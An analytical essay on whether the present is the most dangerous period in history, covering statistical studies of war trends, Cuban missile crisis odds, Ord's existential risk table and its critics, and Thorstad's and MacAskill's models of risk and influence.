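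Apart from jumps during the world wars, the rate at which states started conflicts quadrupled between 1815 and the end of the Cold War, then fell by more than half, according to a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Frequency of conflict initiation worldwide* (2019). Braumoeller found no significant change in how deadly wars were. He told 80,000 Hours that he had hoped Pinker was right, but that only one of the three meanings of "decline" he tested showed a fall, and only after the Cold War.

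The Mershon Center's *What's preventing the next world war?* (2019) combines the two measures in his most alarming estimate. If states fight 50 wars a century, there is about a 13% chance that at least one will kill more than 1% of the world's population in battle. That implies a chance of about 0.28% for each war. With 25 wars, the overall chance would fall to 6.7%, so preventing small wars reduces the risk of a huge one even if each war remains just as likely to escalate.

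*Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (Clauset, Walter and colleagues, 2025) compares battle deaths in each year of a war with those in the next, for conflicts between 1946 and 2008. A tenfold rise was about as common as a tenfold fall. Very large civil wars tended to de-escalate, but wars between states kept their potential to escalate. The finding about interstate wars is less certain, because only 18 of them lasted long enough to measure.

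### Studies that find a change

Other researchers have estimated the date of any change from the data. Nygård, Hjort and Cunen (2020), in *Statistical sightings of better angels*, applied this approach to 95 interstate wars and modelled wars of all sizes, not just the largest. They found that the pattern of battle deaths most likely changed in 1950, for the better. The date is uncertain, since Hjort's earlier estimate was 1965.

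In *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths*, Fagan, Knight and colleagues (2019) allowed for several changes in the sizes of wars over time. Their program splits the sequence of wars where the sizes before and after differ enough, and applies a penalty for each split so that it doesn't treat every fluctuation as a change. After testing it on simulated wars, they were confident in a date only if two different penalties both produced it. The clearest changes came around 1910 and 1950, with weaker signs of others in the 1830s and around 1994. On this evidence, the first half of the twentieth century was unusually violent, and the decades since 1950 may be partly a return to normal.

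Spagat and colleagues argue that the Correlates of War data understate the decline. For the nineteenth century, the dataset counts interstate wars only between states that Britain or France recognized. It therefore lists none in South Asia or sub-Saharan Africa between 1816 and 1913, which makes the century look too peaceful. Spagat and colleagues instead used Project Mars, which lists 252 conventional wars from 1800 to 2011.

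At the pre-1950 rate of 1.34 wars a year, the 61 years after 1950 would have had about 82 wars. There were 49, and the chance of so few would be below one in 10,000 if the rate had not changed. For wars above the median size of 4,178 soldiers killed, the pre-1950 rate implies about 40. There were 28, and the chance of so few would be about 3%. The evidence of a decline is weaker still for bigger wars, partly because there are so few of them. Even for wars above the median size, the test would miss a 30% slowdown more than half the time.

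There is therefore a strong case that conventional wars have become less frequent, but only a weak one that enormous wars have. Neither case establishes how likely a great-power war is, since most wars in these databases did not have great powers on both sides. The data also stop in 2011. Spagat and colleagues calculate that four wars in the top quarter by size between 2012 and 2031 would undo a statistically significant decline in that group, and they think the war in Ukraine is almost certainly one such war.

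### Why different measures disagree

The Project Mars figures show how one set of wars can support opposite conclusions. The table compares 1951–2011 with the nineteenth century.

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Wars per year | Down by almost half, from 1.5 to 0.8 |
| Wars with over 100,000 soldiers killed | Up from 3 to about 7 per century |
| Soldiers killed per year | Up by nearly half |
| Soldiers killed per war | Up to almost three times as many |
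| Soldiers killed per year for every 100,000 people alive | Down by more than half |

Wars became rarer but larger, and world population grew faster than the number of deaths. The second row is based on only seven wars in total, so its result could easily be due to chance.

Deaths per head are the right measure of an average person's risk of dying in battle, but a poor measure of how prone states are to fight. As Clauset told Nautilus, each person's chance of dying in a war can fall while the rate of wars stays the same. He points out that population has grown so much in 200 years that dividing by it nearly always produces a decline, even if wars are as frequent and as large as before. Dividing by world population also assumes that more people in Canada would mean more deaths in a war in Yemen. *Decline of war or end of positive check?* (2020) likewise finds no evidence of decline in war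 sizes when they are not adjusted for population.

Counts of battle deaths also omit most of the people killed in some wars. Project Mars records about 100,000 soldiers killed in China's Taiping rebellion, although the total death toll was probably in the tens of millions. Better medicine also distorts comparisons over time, because many soldiers now survive wounds that would have killed them in 1914. The political scientist Tanisha Fazal therefore argues that part of the apparent decline is illusory. Spagat and colleagues reply that saving lives is one way war has become less deadly. Fazal's point matters more when comparing how willing states are to fight, and theirs when comparing how many people die.

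### Nuclear danger in 1962 and now

The Cuban missile crisis is the usual benchmark for nuclear danger. President Kennedy's adviser Theodore Sorensen wrote that Kennedy later put the odds of the Soviets going to war at "somewhere between one out of three and even". Paul Nitze, a senior Pentagon official, put the chance of nuclear war at one in ten, according to the former defence analyst Daniel Ellsberg. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, thought the risk was small but still too large for comfort.

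Part of this disagreement may arise because the estimates cover different events. Kennedy's odds were for a war, which might have stayed conventional. If such a war had an even chance of turning nuclear, his range implies a 17% to 25% chance of nuclear war.

The peaceful outcome does little to show whose estimate was right. Someone who considered a 1%, 10% and 50% chance of war equally plausible before the crisis would give those figures weights of 41%, 38% and 21% after it ended without war. The outcome counts against 50% but barely helps to distinguish between 1% and 10%. Whoever named the lowest probability would still get the best forecasting score.

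Historians can instead look for evidence of how close the two sides came to war in the Cuban missile crisis, but that evidence is mixed. Soviet forces in Cuba had tactical nuclear weapons that American officials did not know about, so an invasion would have been more dangerous than its planners believed. But Kennedy was also more willing to compromise than most of his advisers knew. He secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey and had a fallback plan for trading them publicly.

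Analysts can compare the Cold War with the present by averaging the danger of the Cuban missile crisis over the whole Cold War. If the crisis in October 1962 carried a one in ten chance of nuclear war, and there was no other risk between 1947 and 1991, the average would be 0.24% a year. A one in three chance would give 0.9%. Any other dangerous moment, such as the false alarms of the early 1980s, would raise both figures.

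In a 2024 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert gave a 5% chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people by 2045, and the median superforecaster gave 1%. These are equivalent to annual chances of about 0.24% and 0.05%. The experts' annual figure matches the Cold War average implied by Nitze's odds and is about a quarter of the average implied by the lower end of Kennedy's. The comparison is rough because the forecasters counted only wars that would kill more than 10 million people.

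Some changes in the conditions behind the risk have raised it, and others have lowered it. In 1962 the United States had more than 25,000 warheads and the Soviet Union had over 3,000. The world total is now less than half their combined number, but still enough for a global catastrophe.

Arms control today looks more like it did in 1962 than in 1991. No treaty limited the superpowers' arsenals during the Cuban missile crisis, and none has limited American and Russian strategic weapons since New START expired in February 2026. Leaders now have a direct line, which Washington and Moscow set up in 1963 because messages had taken hours to arrive during the crisis. But the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists says nuclear adversaries hold almost no talks on keeping their rivalry stable.

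The clearest change is the growth in the number of rivals. Four countries had nuclear weapons in 1962 and nine have them now. China is expanding its arsenal quickly, and India and Pakistan used drones and missiles against each other for the first time in 2025. More rivalries can raise the total risk even if each is safer than the old one. For example, five rivalries that each had a 0.1% annual chance of nuclear war would together have about a 0.5% chance, which is higher than the risk from a single rivalry at 0.4%. Arms limits are also harder to negotiate among three powers, because an arsenal that Washington considers large enough to deter Russia may seem too small to deter Russia and China together.

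### Reasoning from 1914 and the 1930s

Many analysts compare the present with a single earlier crisis instead of counting wars. In *Thinking in Time* (1986), the political scientist Richard Neustadt and the historian Ernest May proposed a procedure for making such comparisons carefully. Decision-makers first separate what they know about the current situation from what is unclear and what they assume. They then list the similarities and differences between the present and the past case before drawing any lesson.

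One of their examples is President Truman's response to North Korea's invasion of the South in 1950. Truman thought of Manchuria, Ethiopia and Austria in the 1930s, where aggressors had met little resistance and gone on to attack other countries. The likeness was real, but a list of differences would have included Korea's division between two governments that each claimed the whole country.

The historian Odd Arne Westad, in the 2024 essay "Sleepwalking Toward War", compares the United States and China with Britain and Germany before 1914. In both cases a fast-growing economy upset the balance of power, and each side came to see the other's actions as hostile despite extensive trade. The political scientist Joseph Nye had rejected the comparison in "1914 Revisited?" (2014). He argued that nuclear weapons let leaders foresee what a great war would do to their countries, and that far fewer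 people now regard war as inevitable or even desirable.

The table applies Neustadt and May's procedure to the dispute.

| Feature | Britain and Germany before 1914 | United States and China now | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balance of power | Germany's industry had overtaken Britain's | China's manufacturing has overtaken America's | Likeness |
| Local crisis that could spread | The Balkans, through alliances | Taiwan, through American commitments | Likeness |
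| Geography | Germany had hostile powers on two borders | An ocean separates the rivals | Difference |
| Expected cost of war | Many leaders expected a short war | Both sides could suffer nuclear destruction | Difference |
| Time to decide | Mobilization plans left days | AI could leave much less | Unclear |
| Estimates of strength | Armies and ships were fairly easy to count | AI capabilities are not | Unclear |

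The most important difference is Nye's point that nuclear weapons make a deliberate great-power war much less attractive than it was in 1914. They offer less protection against a war that starts by mistake, because leaders may misjudge the situation they are in. Rendall and colleagues warn that one side might enter a confrontation without knowing that a cyberattack had already compromised its systems. They also cite the strategist Kenneth Payne, who thinks that an AI system built to assume purely rational opponents might have made errors in the Cuban missile crisis that human officials avoided.

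Westad's comparison helps identify ways a war could start, but it can't show how likely one is. People remember the crisis of 1914 because it led to war. The same alliances had come through crises over Morocco in 1905 and 1911, Bosnia in 1908 and the Balkans in 1912 without a general war, so an observer in 1913 could have used recent history to predict peace. To estimate the probability of war, an analyst has to include crises like these.

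In *Destined for War* (2017), the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison compared the rivalry between the United States and China with 16 cases since about 1500 in which a rising power challenged a ruling one. Twelve of the 16 ended in war, a rate of 75%. But all 12 wars began before 1945, and the two later cases stayed peaceful. Whether the 75% rate applies today therefore depends on whether nuclear weapons changed the odds, which the comparison was supposed to help answer. Critics also dispute which rivalries belong on the list.

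The choice of precedent also affects policy. The usual lesson of 1914 is that leaders should defuse crises and avoid commitments that drag them into war, while that of the 1930s is that they should resist aggression early. Russia's annexations in Ukraine resemble the 1930s more than 1914, because one state is openly seizing territory. But in the 1930s the United States had no alliance that committed it to defend Europe, and no aggressor had nuclear weapons. It remains unclear how far Russia's leaders intend to go, and analysts cannot infer this from either precedent.

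Spagat and colleagues argue that both sides in the Cold War learned from the Korean War to compete without trying to overturn the status quo by force. Washington and Beijing could learn the same restraint, but the superpowers learned it through a war that came close to going nuclear.

### Current forecasts of a major war

In a survey published in February 2025 by the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, about 40% of some 350 strategists expected a world war by 2035. That figure is the share who answered yes, not a probability, but it shows that the idea is no longer a fringe view among specialists. The next table puts probability estimates on a ten-year scale.

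| Basis | Event | Chance in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| One war every 50 years | Great-power war | 18% |
| One war every 200 years | Great-power war | 4.9% |
| Clauset's model with no change | War with as many battle deaths as the Second World War | 5.5% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | Over 10 million deaths from nuclear weapons | 2.4% |
| Braumoeller, at 50 wars a century | Battle deaths above 1% of world population | 1.4% |

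The events differ in size, which explains part of the spread. A great-power war could also stay limited, as the Korean War did, and would then count only in the first two rows.

Experts who expect frequent crises can still disagree widely about how likely war is. Respondents to the Council on Foreign Relations' survey gave a severe crisis over Taiwan an even chance in 2026. If that chance stayed the same every year and one such crisis in ten led to war, the annual risk of war would be 5%, or 40% over a decade. If one in a hundred did, the ten-year risk would be 4.9%. Kennedy, Nitze and Bundy disagreed about the same quantity in 1962, the share of crises that turn into wars.

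## Judging whether the present is the most dangerous period

Even a great-power war would probably leave survivors, so the case that this is the most dangerous period in human history rests mostly on newer threats. Ord made that case in *The Precipice* (2020). Humanity's long survival shows that the chance of nature ending it in any one century is low. In Ord's view, nuclear weapons were the first human-made danger to exceed the natural ones, and some later technologies are far more dangerous. Aird's (2020) database of published existential risk estimates includes Ord's figures for the century to 2120.

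| Source of existential catastrophe | Chance by 2120 |
|---|---|
| Stellar explosion | 1 in 1 billion |
| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1 million |
| Supervolcanic eruption | 1 in 10,000 |
| **All natural risks** | **1 in 10,000** |
| Naturally arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other human-made risks, such as nanotechnology | 1 in 50 |
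| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen human-made risks | 1 in 30 |
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
| **All human-made risks** | **1 in 6** |
| **Total** | **1 in 6** |

Ord's total for human-made risk is about 1,700 times his total for natural risk, and AI accounts for roughly 60% of the human-made total. His estimates for the individual human-made risks add up to 19%, a little more than his total of one in six, but he rounded them heavily.

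Nuclear war accounts for a small share of the risk in Ord's estimates. Without AI, engineered pandemics and the "other" and "unforeseen" items, his total for human-made risks would be about 0.3%. So the dangerous period may have begun in 1945, but by his figures nearly all of the danger comes from technologies that did not exist then.

### How Ord reached the figures, and his 2024 review

According to *Summary of The Precipice*, Ord starts with an initial impression of a risk's size and adjusts it to the scientific evidence. An alternative is to treat a risk as negligible until strong evidence shows otherwise.

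For AI, he estimated about a 50% chance that people will create something more intelligent than humanity this century, in line with surveys of experts and the public. He gave a 20% chance that humanity would then lose control of its future, and multiplied the two to get 10%. For nuclear war, he multiplied a 5% chance of a full-scale war by a 2% chance that it would end humanity's potential. The 2% is low partly because he knew of no scientific pathway from a war with current arsenals to extinction. He said that each estimate could easily be three times too high or too low.

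In February 2024, Ord reviewed four of the risks but gave no new numbers. He had rounded most of his earlier numbers to the nearest factor of ten, and none of the risks had changed by that much.

He judged that climate risk had fallen. Emissions were heading for a path between the two lowest of the four standard scenarios. The UN's climate panel had also narrowed its estimate of how much a doubling of carbon dioxide would warm the planet. The likely range went from 1.5–4.5 °C to 2.5–4 °C, which made extreme warming less likely. Nuclear risk had risen because of the war in Ukraine and the approaching end of New START. The MacArthur Foundation, which had supplied about 45% of the funding for work on nuclear peace and arms reduction, had also left the field.

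He saw no clear trend in the risks from pandemics and AI. Scientists had developed several COVID-19 vaccines within a year, compared with a previous record of ten years, but Britain and the United States then spent disappointingly little on preparing for the next pandemic. Governments had begun to take AI risk seriously, but the largest technology companies were now racing one another.

Ord was somewhat reassured that language models were not inherently agents and might level off near human ability because they learn from human writing. Both reasons are weaker now that developers have built agents from language models, including those in the incidents of summer 2026, and AI has solved a Millennium Prize problem.

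### How wrong the figures could be

Ord's table is one person's judgement, and other estimates differ enormously. In Aird's database, James Fodor, who wrote a critical review of the book, gives 0.05% for AI and 0.0002% for extinction from engineered pandemics. Ord's figures are 200 times and about 17,000 times higher, although Fodor considered only one route to an AI catastrophe. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris gives 50% for AI alone. Aird warns that the estimates are not independent, because many of the people who made them had seen one another's numbers.

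In *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, Aird doubts that anyone can know existential risks to within a factor of three. He also finds the term "unaligned AI" ambiguous. The term might cover only systems that seize power, or also systems that make catastrophic mistakes, obey a malicious owner or destabilize nuclear strategy. If Ord meant only the first kind, his estimate of the total risk from AI would be higher than one in ten.

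*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* goes further and rejects such forecasts as a basis for policy. Ord anticipates part of this objection in his book, where he writes that someone who put the AI risk at one in 100 would still have reason to treat it as a global priority.

Comparing the present with the distant past requires even less precision, because the estimates of human-made risk add up to about 1,700 times the natural risk.

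The blogger titotal (2026) argues in the essay *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?* that errors could be that large. The essay applies the "optimizer's curse" to rankings of threats. When analysts rank uncertain estimates, the highest is likely to be an overestimate. Suppose ten threats all have the same true probability, and each estimate is typically too high or too low by a factor of ten. The highest estimate will typically be about 30 times too high. If the typical error is a factor of 100, the highest will be about 1,000 times too high.

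In titotal's model, the estimate for the top threat is too high by a median factor of more than 50,000, or more than 100 under milder assumptions. Dividing Ord's AI estimate by 50,000 would give one in 500,000, well below the natural total. But the result depends on the size of the errors relative to the real differences between threats, and titotal concedes that the factor could be orders of magnitude higher or lower. The curse should be weaker for a panel's median because some individual errors cancel out, though shared errors remain. Even if all the estimates for human-made risks were 100 times too high, their total would still be about 17 times the natural total.

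More data may not settle the question soon. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal notes that extrapolating from the deaths AI has caused so far would probably give a very low chance of extinction. But that estimate would be based on current systems, and the worry is about future ones.

### Making the comparison with the past fair

A fair comparison uses the same outcome for both periods, and the result depends heavily on which outcome is chosen. By Ord's figures, existential risk is about 1,700 times the natural level. The gap is far smaller for catastrophes that kill a tenth of humanity. The list of epidemics since 429 BC includes two this deadly, the Plague of Justinian and the Black Death, which implies about a 6% chance of one in a period as long as 2022 to 2100. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 9% chance of such a catastrophe from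 any cause by 2100, and experts gave 20%. By this measure, the present is about one and a half to three times as dangerous as the long-run average. Including past wars and famines would narrow the gap further.

The estimates must also cover the same length of time. Ord's one in six covers a century, while the usual benchmark for nuclear danger is the Cuban missile crisis, which lasted two weeks. The next table therefore gives every estimate as an annual existential risk. The Cold War figure is Nitze's one in ten chance of nuclear war over Cuba multiplied by Ord's 2% chance that a full-scale war would end humanity's potential.

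| Period | Annual existential risk |
|---|---|
| Before 1945, natural risks only | 0.0001% |
| 1947–1991, if the missile crisis was the only danger | 0.005% |
| 1962 alone | 0.2% |
| Average year from 2020 to 2120, all risks | 0.18% |

An average year of the coming century is almost 40 times as dangerous as an average Cold War year, but about as dangerous as 1962. Kennedy gave higher odds of war, between one in three and even. By his odds, 1962 was about 3.7 to 5.5 times as dangerous as an average year now if any such war would have turned nuclear, and about two to three times as dangerous if there was only an even chance of that. These comparisons are rough because Ord's 2% was an estimate for a future war. The risk he estimates is also unlikely to be spread evenly over the century, since most of it depends on AI that surpasses humanity. If such AI arrives in the 2030s, the years around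 its arrival will be far more dangerous than the average, and 2026 may be less dangerous.

Analysts should also allow for how little earlier people could have destroyed. Even the most reckless medieval ruler could not have ended humanity, so comparing existential risk across periods mostly measures the growth of destructive power and gives little evidence of whether people have become more careful. In an invented example, an earlier century had a 50% chance of the worst war its weapons allowed, which would have killed 2% of humanity, while the present century has a 5% chance of its worst war, which would kill half. The worst possible war would now be ten times less likely, but the expected share of humanity killed would have risen from 1% to 2.5%.

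Technology has also made people safer from nature. *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (MacAskill, 2020) reports that astronomers have found all the near-Earth asteroids more than 10 kilometres across and over 95% of those larger than one kilometre. But natural risk was already so low that eliminating it would barely change Ord's estimate of total risk.

Finally, analysts should judge both periods using the same knowledge. Ord gives two separate reasons for lowering his climate estimate. Efforts to cut emissions reduced the risk itself, while research on warming showed that the risk had been lower all along. Only the reduction from those efforts makes the present safer than 2019. An analyst who compared Ord's old estimate for 2019 with a new one for today would therefore overstate how much the risk has fallen.

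### The time-of-perils hypothesis

If "most dangerous" includes the future, risk must be higher now than in any earlier or later period. The astronomer Carl Sagan suggested in the 1990s that civilizations invent technologies that can destroy them, and that those that learn to limit these technologies survive this "time of perils". Under this hypothesis, existential risk is high now and will fall to a very low level if humanity survives the next few centuries.

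Evidence that the present is more dangerous than the past does not show that it is more dangerous than the future. Risk might keep rising as technology advances, making later centuries more dangerous than this one. It might also stay constant, and at one in six per century, humanity would have a 16% chance of lasting another thousand years and about a one in 9,000 chance of lasting five thousand.

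*Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) argues against the second claim on evolutionary grounds. It describes existential risk as a rapid and predictable result of general intelligence, which therefore undermines the species that has it. By contrast, it notes that one family of bacteria has lasted hundreds of millions of years without endangering itself. If the argument is right, people should expect new dangers to keep appearing. But humans are the only species known to have developed technology that could wipe them out, and one case whose outcome is still unknown can't establish a general rule.

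### Thorstad's model

The second claim also affects how much it is worth to reduce risk now. The philosopher Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, shows this with a simple model that Ord and Thomas Adamczewski had developed. Let *r* be the existential risk in each century and *v* the value of a century of human life, both constant. A century counts only if humanity survives it, so the expected value of the future is:

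*V* = *v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*

Now suppose someone removes a fraction *f* of this century's risk and does not affect later centuries. The risk falls from *r* to (1 − *f*)*r*, so the chance of surviving the century rises by *fr*. If humanity survives, it gains this century's value and then faces the same expected future as before:

*v* + *v*(1 − *r*)/*r* = *v*/*r*

The value of the action is the extra chance of survival multiplied by what survival is worth:

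*fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv*

The risk *r* cancels out, so halving it is worth the same whether it is high or low. Halving a 20% risk adds ten percentage points to the chance of a future worth five centuries, and halving a 2% risk adds one point to the chance of a future worth 50 centuries, so each is worth half a century. Because a higher risk also means a shorter future to save, this model doesn't support giving the risk priority over problems such as poverty just because it is high, as people who think it is high often do.

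More generous assumptions raise the estimated value of reducing risk less than one might expect. In *High risk, low reward*, the later version of the paper, cutting a 20% risk by a tenth in every future century is worth only five-ninths of a century. If each century's value grows with the square of the number of centuries elapsed, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 4.5 present centuries at a 20% risk, but about 50,000 at a 0.2% risk.

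The result changes completely if risk later drops. Suppose risk stays at *r* for *N* centuries and then falls to *s*, which makes the safe future worth *S* = *v*(1 − *s*)/*s*. The value of the same action becomes:

*fv*[1 − (1 − *r*)^*N*] + *fr*(1 − *r*)^(*N* − 1) × *S*

The first part is never more than *v*. The second is the extra chance of surviving this century, multiplied by the chance of surviving the other dangerous centuries and by the value of the safe future. The table shows the value, measured in present centuries, of cutting a 20% risk by a tenth.

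| Later risk per century | 2 dangerous centuries | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (no drop) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 27 | 3.0 |

The bottom row uses Ord's figure for all natural risks. If the danger lasts two centuries and then falls to that level, the action is worth 1,600 times as much as it would be with no drop. If the danger falls only to 1%, the action is worth 16 times as much.

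Critics find it strange to assume a constant risk after the dangerous period, because any constant risk makes eventual extinction practically certain. They expect a larger and richer civilization to be harder to destroy and to spend more on safety, and note that engineers routinely make failures thousands of times rarer. They also argue that a future century could be worth vastly more than the present one. These objections to the model's numbers are reasonable, but anyone who expects risk to keep falling still needs to explain what would reduce it that much.

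### Reasons to expect a drop

Space settlement is one proposed cause of a future drop in risk. A single asteroid could not destroy settlements on several planets, but by Ord's figures natural disasters make up less than a thousandth of the total risk. Thorstad thinks an AI system able to take control of Earth could probably reach Mars too, and people who released a deadly pathogen here could probably carry it to nearby planets. Settlements around distant stars would have years of warning, but people won't build them for many millennia. In the model, a drop in risk that comes after such a long dangerous period has almost no value.

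Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser. Ord compares it to a young person who could become more prudent, patient and united. *High risk, low reward* objects that neither explains why this should happen quickly or how much it would reduce risk. In the case of unity, for example, a country with 5% of the world's population already has reason to care about the harm to that 5%, so a government that represented everyone would have at most 20 times as much reason to act. The increase would be smaller for larger countries.

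That calculation leaves out an important benefit of cooperation. Two rivals that end an arms race can remove a danger that neither could remove alone, even if neither cares more about the future than before. In his 2024 review, Ord pointed to early steps such as the Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries and the European Union agreed to cooperate on AI risks. He expected lasting institutions to take decades. Agreements can also lapse, as New START did.

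Thorstad considers an economic argument by Leopold Aschenbrenner one of the best for thinking that risk will fall. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so a rational society moves workers and research into safety. In Aschenbrenner's model, risk rises with consumption and falls with spending on safety. Under some conditions, risk first rises and then falls towards zero, much as some kinds of pollution rise and then fall as countries grow rich.

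Thorstad objects that the largest risks come from new technology, not from consumption. Safety research can also create dangers, since equipment that deflects asteroids away from Earth could direct them towards it. And the model assumes that society spends the best possible amount on safety, although each country would rather let others pay. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) adds that people who think extinction is likely have less incentive to prevent it, because they have reason to consume now instead of investing in a future that may not come.

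Different assumptions reverse the result. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) includes a scenario in which extinction risk grows slowly with consumption and no safety spending offsets it. Extinction is then certain eventually, and faster growth brings it sooner. The two models disagree mainly because only Aschenbrenner's allows society to buy enough safety, and neither model is evidence that real governments will do so.

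AI could cause the fastest drop in risk. A capable enough system might detect new pathogens, enforce treaties or manage every other risk. Thorstad deliberately leaves this possibility aside, and that omission is the most important gap in the case against the time-of-perils hypothesis, because AI is also the largest risk in Ord's table. If humanity survived the arrival of such a system and the system made the world safe within this century, the value in the bottom row of the table would rise to 200 centuries.

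But a system powerful enough to prevent every catastrophe could also impose a permanent tyranny, which is an existential catastrophe by Bostrom's definition. Safe AI in one country would not stop a rival from building a dangerous system unless someone could enforce limits everywhere. LEAP's median forecasts for rapid AI progress imply that the annual chance of an AI catastrophe falls by only half after 2050, far less than the hypothesis requires.

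### Whether the present is also the most influential time

The philosopher Derek Parfit wrote that "we live during the hinge of history", meaning that the next few centuries could decide everything that follows. His claim is partly about how much influence people have, and they can have little even in a very dangerous period.

MacAskill measures a period's influence by how much good a person can expect to do by spending a given amount of money or time directly instead of investing it for later. The comparison matters to donors because money invested at a 5% real return grows about 17,000-fold in 200 years. Giving now makes sense only if present opportunities are good enough to make up for that lost growth.

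MacAskill's first argument is about base rates. If a trillion trillion people are still to come, the chance that a randomly chosen person is among the million most influential is one in a million trillion. With only a hundred trillion people to come, it is one in 100 million. Raising that chance to one in ten would require evidence about ten million times as likely if the person is among that million as if they are not. A typical positive result from a randomized trial is only about three times as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it is false. MacAskill thinks people who believe they live at the decisive moment are more likely to be mistaken. More than 2,000 years ago, the Chinese statesman Li Si also saw his own time as decisive, urging his ruler to conquer rival states because it was "the one moment in 10,000 ages".

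His second argument is inductive. An educated European in 1600 didn't know about most existential risks, could have done nothing about asteroids, and held moral views that most people now reject. Even in 1970, people could do little about risks from AI. Influence has grown with knowledge, and knowledge should keep growing, so later generations will probably be able to do more good than this one.

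MacAskill accepts that the present is unusual. Humanity still lives on one planet, so a single group can affect all of it. The economy is also growing at a rate that can't last. Even at 2% a year, in 10,000 years the economy would be 10¹⁹ times its present size for every atom in the galaxy. He concludes that influence could plausibly peak in the next few millennia, but sees no strong reason to place that peak in the present.

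In *The hinge of history hypothesis*, Mogensen (2022) replies that the base-rate argument changes the question. MacAskill assumes that humanity will survive and spread through the galaxy, while Parfit thought the period decisive because survival was in doubt. If humanity may die out soon, the number of future people is uncertain, and dividing by the average number gives the wrong answer. The analyst has to calculate the chance for each possible population size and then average the results.

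Suppose there is a 10% chance that the 7.7 billion people in Mogensen's example are the last. If they are the last, each has a one in 7,700 chance of being among the million most influential. Multiplying by 10% gives at least one in 77,000 overall, more than ten trillion times MacAskill's figure. The strength of evidence needed to reach one in ten falls from a factor of ten million to about 8,600. That is still very strong evidence to expect from informal arguments about the future, so Mogensen's correction removes most, but not all, of the base-rate objection.

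Mogensen also finds MacAskill's distinction between spending and investing unclear. MacAskill counts time spent recruiting other altruists as an investment, but treats shaping an era's values as a way someone in 1600 might have had direct influence. And a donor needs to know whether spending now does more good than investing now, rather than whether it does more good than spending did in 1600. If spending and investing had always been equally valuable, and the value of both had risen over time, the trend MacAskill describes would give no reason to wait.
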